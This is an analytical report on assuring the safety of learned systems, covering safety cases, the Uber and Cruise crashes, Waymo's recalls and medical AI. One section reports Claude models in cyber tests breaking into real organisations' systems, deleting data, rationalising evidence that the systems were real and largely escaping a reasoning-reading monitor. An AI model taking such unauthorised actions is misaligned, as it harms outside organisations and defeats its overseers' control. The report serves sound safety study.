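*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at the British company Wayve, addresses how to argue that an end-to-end driving system is safe. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adapts each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 to learned components, but still describes the understanding of how to use them safely as "in its infancy".

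### Aviation and medicine

Aviation has a similar difficulty. The National Academies list DO-178C as the software standard for aviation. Salay and colleagues note that aerospace, like the car industry, assumes developers can fully specify a component and check it against the specification.

Medical regulators can rely more on clinical results. Sánchez describes a trial of a learned system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its answers. Among 900 people with diabetes, the system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. These results met targets set in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and nobody had to trace the network's behaviour back to a written definition of a diseased eye.

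Even with no failures, a trial of 900 people can only show that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That may be good enough for a screening test that gets people to a specialist sooner, but not for a flight controller that must fail less than once in a billion hours.

Doctors who supervise AI remain responsible for their decisions. According to Sánchez, the ethicist Daniel Sokol reported in September 2026 that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service had received its first claims involving AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to have a reason for accepting it beyond the fact that the AI made it.

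### Rebuilding the process around data

The National Academies proposed changes to the whole engineering process in their 2025 report. They start from the idea that a learned component's specification is its training data. Since nobody can collect every combination of inputs, the specification always has gaps. Safety then depends on the component responding sensibly to inputs between its training examples, which is hard to guarantee for some learning methods.

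The committee therefore recommends that designers begin with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain with parked cars nearby. For each scenario and each learned component, the designers decide how much training data they need and how it should vary. They then set an accuracy target. A stricter target requires more data but leaves fewer errors for the rest of the system to handle.

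A learning curve shows how accuracy improves with more data, which helps developers decide whether to collect more. Suppose a detector trained on 100,000 images misses 3% of pedestrians, and its error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images. To reduce the error to 0.3%, the developers would need 10 million images, a hundred times as many.

George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says that many machine-learning researchers are satisfied with 95% or 97% accuracy, whereas safety engineers would like an error rate of 10⁻⁹ (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). On the same curve, the detector would need about 90 billion billion images to reach that error rate. Even if its error were inversely proportional to the amount of data, it would need 3 trillion. Real curves differ, but the calculation shows why the committee wants redundancy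 and guardrails around the component as well as better training.

Under this approach, developers also make errors in dangerous scenarios count more during training, instead of minimising the average error, and they check the result in each scenario separately.

A separate team should do the checking, with its own data requirements and its own test images. If the developers forgot about people in wheelchairs when they collected training data, they will probably forget them in the test data too. The committee suggests having several teams write requirements independently. Agreement between their lists is some evidence that the requirements are right, and any difference points to a possible gap. The checkers should also test whether the model relies on shortcuts, for example by changing an image's background to see whether the answer changes.

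Checking each scenario separately takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians in one scenario, a team needs about 3,000 test cases without a miss. A catalogue of 500 scenarios would therefore require about 1.5 million test cases. A factory robot with a few dozen scenarios would be much easier to test than a car.

In Finding 3-8 of the report, the committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. It reasons that their statistical assumptions give little weight to rare events, so nobody can be sure they will work equally well in every situation. The committee says developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain, the conditions in which the system may operate.

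The finding is an expert committee's judgement, not an experimental result, but the evidence on rare cases, testing and robustness supports it well. The proposed remedy, scenario-based development, is less certain. The committee calls it promising, but it also reports that a car will meet new kinds of objects even inside its operational domain, and no team can verify accuracy for a scenario missing from the catalogue. To address this, the committee proposes a continuing process in which operators detect new things, collect data on them, retrain the component and check it again.

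### A safety case for a battery

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It gives the reasons a system is safe enough, which test results alone don't provide. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is information such as a test result, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly.

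Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS for building safety cases for learned components. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, developers build the safety case alongside the component and collect evidence at every stage, from gathering data to deployment. They must also look for the component's limitations.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can then overheat uncontrollably. The study used ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 rather than AMLAS, but its results fit the AMLAS approach.

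The top claim in a safety case might be that the network's estimates will not cause the car to overcharge its battery dangerously. To support this claim, developers need a requirement for the network, suitable data, test results and protection during use.

| Part of the argument | What the study provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low | A limit on how low it may be |
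| Data | Six cycles of discharging the battery | Charging, extreme temperatures and old batteries |
| Testing | One faulty bit can cause a large error | Evidence that the car detects such faults |
| Protection in use | A design for a conventional monitor | Tests of the monitor |

The testing row comes from a fault-injection experiment. The computer scales each sensor reading to between 0 and 1 and stores it as 64 bits. Skoglund and colleagues forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or at 1 and compared the new estimates with the original ones. A single faulty bit can double a reading of 0.75 to 1.5 or reduce it almost to zero. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate. Faults that forced a bit to 0 distorted the temperature data most, but these temperature errors had the least effect on the estimate, so engineers could not have predicted the danger from the size of the sensor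 error alone.

The monitor is a small conventional program that can block an estimate when the voltage or temperature looks dangerous. It is much easier to verify than the network, but if both read the same faulty voltage sensor, they may fail together. An engineer who writes out the argument has a good chance of noticing this, because the claim "the monitor catches dangerous estimates" needs its own evidence.

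This evidence does not yet justify accepting the top claim. Skoglund and colleagues tested a published research model, so the result is not a criticism of a car maker. The exercise is useful because it turns a vague worry about a neural network into a list of missing tests.

According to Chen and colleagues, evidence for AMLAS is expensive to produce, people have to do most of the work by hand, and the method gives little guidance on components that keep learning after deployment.

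### Language models at the wheel

A car maker that buys a language model has much less to put in such a table. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested a research system that lets people control a car by voice. One program transcribes the speech, and a language model then chooses a command such as "stop" or "change lane". The researchers spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four language models.

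The system took an average of 1.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.7 seconds with Claude Opus 4.5. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 51 and 101 metres in those times. A human chauffeur would also need a moment to respond to a passenger, but the system once took 105 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which is far longer than a person would need.

Some responses were wrong as well as slow. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help when told "Stop here please". When someone asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, Claude Opus 4.5 received an empty transcription and chose to change to the left lane. A safe system would have done nothing or asked the person to repeat the request.

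Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and all four models are now old. The experiment shows only that these failures are possible, which is all Feakins and colleagues claim. Their more lasting finding is that the solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 did not adequately support parts of the safety argument they wrote for delayed steering.

ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short passages on value alignment, which it defines as AI behaviour that matches human values and what people intend the system to do. It suggests measures such as adversarial testing and changing the rewards used in training. A car maker can do the testing, but it usually can't change how another company's closed model is trained or trace its training data. Lee and colleagues add that the supplier may update the model without notice, after which the safety case describes a model that is no longer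 in the car.

### Paperwork

A company could comply with every standard and still build a dangerous car. Chen and colleagues report that engineers sometimes write the safety argument to document decisions they have already made. The usual diagrams show how an argument is structured, but not whether its evidence is sound. Critics also consider the traditional process slow and expensive, and say it hinders innovation.

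There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Chen et al. and Lee et al. illustrate their methods with case studies, which can show that a method is workable but not that it prevents accidents. A fair comparison would be hard because industries that use safety cases, such as aviation and nuclear power, also have strict inspections and highly trained staff, which may contribute more to their good safety records.

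Safety cases are therefore justified mainly by their ability to expose gaps, as with the battery. This works only if someone writes the safety case early enough to change the design and reviewers are willing to reject it. Reviewers may also be susceptible to something like automation bias. Like a marked spot on a mammogram, a well-organised document that concludes "acceptably safe" is a suggestion, but it takes much more work to check.

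Assurance 2.0, a newer approach, deals with this by requiring engineers to write down reasons why the argument might be wrong, called defeaters. For the battery, one defeater would be "the voltage sensor can give wrong readings to the network and the monitor at the same time". The engineers must then refute it, fix the design or openly accept the remaining risk.

Chen and colleagues say Assurance 2.0 aims for confidence so strong that no credible new information would overturn it. That aim seems unrealistic for a car that will meet objects missing from its training data. But a reviewer can still check a list of specific doubts, and a regulator can ask which of them led the company to change the car.

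## What accident investigations show

An accident investigation starts from the harm and works backwards, unlike a safety case, which engineers write before anything goes wrong. Investigators often reconstruct the actions of each part of the system to within a fraction of a second. But an investigation can't show how often such accidents happen, because investigators choose cases that ended in harm.

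Uber's self-driving test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian there in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, studied the fatal trip closely and had no reason to study the earlier ones, although many of them probably had the same weaknesses. By the 3/*n* rule, even 50,000 trips without a death would only have ruled out a rate above about one death in 17,000 trips.

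Investigators rarely see the accidents that a safety measure prevented. In every case they study, at least one measure failed or was missing, and the failure or omission tends to look obvious in hindsight. Investigations are therefore good evidence of how a system can fail, but weak evidence of how much a precaution is worth overall.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

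The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when it first detected the woman about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact. It could have stopped from that speed in 2.1 seconds. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB doesn't use the four categories of safety engineering, so the last column is an interpretation.

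| Seconds before impact | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Inherently safe design: Uber allowed 45 mph at night with software that did not expect people to cross there |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The label changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Safety reserve: the car does not slow down while it is unsure |
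| 1.5 | The system detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Safety reserve: it still does not slow down for the object |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Safe fail: no emergency braking |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown | Safe fail: no hard braking to soften the impact |
| 0.02 | The operator, who has just looked up, turns the wheel at 39 mph | Procedural safeguard: nobody had made sure that she was watching the road |

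The changing labels did so much damage because the system discarded its record of where an object had been whenever the label changed. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. The system therefore tracked a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and until the last moments it did not predict that any of them would enter the car's path. The wrong labels presumably came from a learned component, but Uber's engineers chose the rule that erased the record of her movement.

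The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms, a problem for any detector of rare events, would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system braked hard only if this could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the system sounded an alarm and slowed down gently.

Without this rule, the car could have started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency. At Uber's permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at roughly 17 mph instead of 39, with about a fifth of the energy. Uber would also have had to relax its limit on how quickly the braking force could build up. After the crash, it removed the delay and quadrupled that limit.

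The Volvo had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test on a closed track, a standard car of this model also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

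The operator, the last remaining safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

Uber had made such distraction more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. When Uber did check, it found 18 other operators breaking its phone policy. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan.

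The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

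Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that the companies commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise filed the law firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). That report draws on interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors, but none with regulators, and it doesn't assess the cars' safety. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that GM was also a client of the law firm and that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions.

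In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced the events together from both reports. He advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The details that reflect badly on Cruise are therefore probably more reliable than those that excuse it.

The Cruise car missed several chances to respond to the danger before it hit the woman. While she was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned component predicted that she would leave the lane in time. She did, but oncoming traffic then blocked her in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise car had predicted paths for both the woman and the Nissan that showed they might collide, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car lost track of her. She entered its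 lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, but the car did not command braking until half a second later.

The car then made things worse with a response meant to make it safe. It wrongly registered a side impact and, about a twentieth of a second after stopping, set off for the kerb to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, it also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

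Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash. But that decision depended on diagnosing the first collision correctly, and the diagnosis used tracking data from software that had just lost the pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because one of its wheels was slipping against her body, and it treated the slipping as a problem with its own movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

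Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was not a reliability failure in the narrow sense. But the firm accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving again. Koopman argues the car should have waited for them. He suspects Cruise chose a quick pullover partly because people had criticised its cars for blocking traffic, which is plausible but unproven. He also thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash is a reason not to rely too much on safety drivers, but even its distracted operator braked within a second of the impact.

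The company's procedures failed too. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise representatives who met regulators that day planned to rely on the full video to show the dragging, so they did not mention it. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's cars continued to drive in California for three weeks, presumably with the same flaw, until the state suspended the company's permits. Cruise then recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

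### Language models on the real internet

Both cars had trouble recognising a person. Four incidents in tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, provide some evidence about whether much more capable systems would avoid such accidents. Anthropic examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026.

As in AISI's hacking tests, each model had to find information hidden in a practice target. The instructions said that it had no internet access. In fact, a configuration mistake in a test environment built by an outside company had left the connection open. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards it normally puts on released models, as is usual in such tests. All four models went on to enter systems that belonged to real organisations:

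- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, copied data about the company's users and deleted some records.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down, and broke into unrelated systems instead. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
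- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so did not work because of another configuration mistake. It then broke into another organisation's machine.

The open connection was a failed barrier, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* went further and described the incidents as a problem with the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures.

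That explanation seems incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September, the company thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. In a separate AISI test, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions there.

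The investigators replayed the events with changes, which is impossible after a car crash. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the real internet, but it interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue its task.

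At one point in the replays, giving the model stronger evidence that the internet was real increased how often its output stated this, from about 11% of runs to 88%, but the model took unauthorised actions about as often as before. Telling it outright that the target was a live system did stop it from publishing the package by the original route.

Written reminders were also a weak safeguard because their effect faded within a few steps. When the investigators reminded the model to use only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

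One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have failed along with the model. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Other monitors, which Anthropic uses to block actions as they happen, would have caught the incident.

In the original run, the internal research model also had no simple way to fail safely. When the investigators told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every replay that started near the loss of its target. Its decision to stop in the original run may have been lucky, because in replays from that moment it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

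These results come from Anthropic's investigation of its own models, and other language models did much of the classifying. Anthropic has given METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, access for an independent investigation. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model attacked real systems, according to TechSpot, and a later search found a seventh. These counts give some indication of how common such attacks were, but they don't show how often a model would attack if it could reach real systems. Estimating that would require counting only the runs with a working connection.

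### Would better components have prevented the harm?

| Accident | What the learned component got wrong | What the system around it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | It never recognised the pedestrian | Emergency braking, a second operator, checks on operators |
| Cruise, 2023 | It lost track of the pedestrian | A rule to stay still after an impact until a person had checked |
| Claude tests, 2026 | The models explained away evidence that the systems were real | A closed connection, active safeguards, a working way to give up |

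A more capable detector would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. Uber simulated the crash with its software from six months later, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But by then the engineers knew which accident they had to prevent, and they had changed the written rules as well as the detection. The Volvo's factory brake would probably have saved her too, without any improvement to Uber's system.

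Better detection can also make the human operator a worse backup. The NTSB notes that people are worse at noticing failures when an automated system rarely fails. It found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two Tesla crashes as well, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. As an invented example, suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians and an alert operator catches 80 of those misses, leaving 20. If an improved detector misses only 50, but the operator has become complacent and catches only 20 of them, 30 remain, more than before the improvement. A large enough improvement would outweigh the lost attention, but a company that improves its detector should check again how well its operators catch misses.

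Better tracking would probably have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, and quicker braking could have kept the Cruise car from hitting the pedestrian. But some Cruise staff considered it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and one called the idea an "insane hypothetical". A team that thinks this way is unlikely to train or test for other unusual accidents. A rule to stay still after any impact would have prevented the dragging, because the car detected the collision even though it misclassified it.

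The Claude incidents are the clearest case in which more capability was not the remedy. The models needed considerable skill to do this damage, and Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it ignored. Anthropic later put eight models into a simulated version of the test that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Mythos 5.1, which is more capable, did so in 33%, and three older models did so in 21% to 27%. Capability alone doesn't explain these differences. Anthropic thinks changes in training made the newer models better, but it has not found a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. The rates are also hard to interpret because the models usually decided, correctly this time, that the test was a simulation.

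In all three cases, a fairly simple measure outside the learned component would probably have prevented most of the harm. These measures have drawbacks that are easy to underestimate in hindsight. Uber limited its car's automatic braking because needless hard braking is dangerous, and a robotaxi that waits for a person after every bump will sometimes block an ambulance. Investigators of a single crash can't weigh these drawbacks against the lives saved, because they would need to know how often each situation occurs across a whole fleet.

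## What the records of deployed systems show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest record of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the cars have also driven past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones, in some cases after the company thought it had fixed the problem.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. For crashes causing any injury, Waymo's rate was 0.67 and the human benchmark was 3.77. The table converts the published rates and reductions into numbers of crashes.

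| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so the true rate could plausibly be almost three times the observed rate. Even then, Waymo would have about 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

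The human benchmarks come from police crash reports and state estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's analysts count only passenger vehicles in the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The estimated reduction in injuries depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

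The analysts also adjust the injury rate for human drivers upward because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, which probably biases that comparison slightly against Waymo.

The human benchmark still doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

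A bigger concern is that Waymo does the analysis itself. However, federal rules require it to report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and it publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. An earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), was peer reviewed. It covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with a plausible range of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers. The reduction at intersections was still 96% after the mileage had grown almost fivefold, so the earlier result was not due to luck.

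The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo has driven nearly 275 million miles, the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the calculation assumed no deaths over that distance, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but then moved off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains why.

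The software had long included a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous by itself.

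Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car first stopped correctly while the bus was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but this looks more like a failure of the human backup than of the software, which had stopped the car correctly.

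In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's software fix for school bus violations had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

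The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If the cars had passed 20 stopped buses in those two months and 30 in the following six, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. To judge the fix, the regulator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

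### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had similar trouble with freeway construction. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. According to the filing, this happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

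Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. New software improved the recognition of construction zones and slowed cars that might be in one. Slowing down adds a safety margin outside the detector because it helps even when detection is uncertain. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo cars drove into closed lanes 11 more times, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A Waymo car also tried to pass police officers who were slowing down freeway traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit to bar it from the state's freeways. The department's reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped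 freeway trips in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Two more recalls followed later that month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a flooding recall in May, which brings the total to five within a year.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still signalling |
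| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything in the 11 latest lane incidents. Eleven incidents without a collision are only enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision risk above about 24% per incident. Three of the incidents happened on the same day, so they were not fully independent, which weakens the evidence further.

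For now, Waymo is dealing with closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways. This removes the hazard completely but makes passengers' trips longer. The company fixed the hand-signal problem with a software update before it filed the recall.

### How both can be true

These failures hardly affect the crash statistics, partly because of what the statistics count. A car that drives past a school bus without touching anyone adds nothing to the injury rate, however dangerous the manoeuvre was. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child suffered minor injuries, so that crash should count towards the rate. The published comparison leaves out freeways, so the freeway incidents would not affect it even if someone had been hurt. It therefore gives no information about the roads covered by California's restriction.

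Averaging over all miles can also hide a dangerous fault. Suppose a Waymo car encounters a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, wrongly drives past one in 20, and seriously injures a child in one of every 1,000 such passes. This would add 0.005 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall serious-crash rate would rise from about 0.011 to 0.016 per million miles, still more than 90% below the human benchmark. Over 271.3 million miles, the fault would cause one or two extra crashes, too few to distinguish from chance.

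The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a regulator can reasonably object to one kind of behaviour by a fleet that is much safer than human drivers overall. A parent whose child takes the bus can fairly ask for both a low overall crash rate and cars that stop for buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

Failures in a fleet also tend to come in groups, because the cars run the same software. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May. When a human driver misunderstands a row of cones, the mistake doesn't spread to thousands of other drivers. But a company can correct its whole fleet within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

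The crash record combines many software releases, so it is weaker evidence about the newest one. Waymo drove about 215 million of its miles between February 2025 and June 2026, or 12.6 million a month on average. At that pace, about five weeks without a serious crash could be enough to show that a new release causes fewer of them than human drivers. Showing that it is as good as Waymo's own record would take another 271 million miles without a serious crash. A new release could therefore be several times worse than its predecessor for months before the difference showed up in the crash data. The school-bus error in the August 2025 release caused no known crashes, and Waymo found it by looking for the behaviour itself.

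### Hospital records

Hospitals have a harder time keeping such records. A crash is obvious and the law requires Waymo to report it, but a patient whose illness a model missed looks much like any other patient who got worse.

The best-known past example is the sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases. Epic, the medical-records company that developed it, had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 63% at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays there.

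The model flagged a patient who had not promptly received antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. This count is closer to a measure of the whole system, because an alert adds little when doctors are already treating the patient.

Recalls are a rougher guide to how deployed systems perform. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them in 182 events, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The high share of early recalls suggests that checks before authorisation missed faults that appeared in ordinary use.

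The other 890 devices may be no safer. A device may have no recalls because it works well, because few hospitals use it, or because nobody has checked its results. Recall counts are especially poor at revealing performance drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or treatments change. If a scanner program crashes, staff will notice the same day. But if the share of tumours it finds falls from 90% in its first year to 84% in its third, its reports will still look normal, and a hospital can discover the decline only by comparing them with later diagnoses.

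### Who gets the credit?

Waymo's record measures the cars, the learned software and everything the company has built around them. A simple model shows why the crash rate can't separate these:

$$\text{harmful crashes} = \text{dangerous errors} \times \text{share the other safeguards fail to stop}$$

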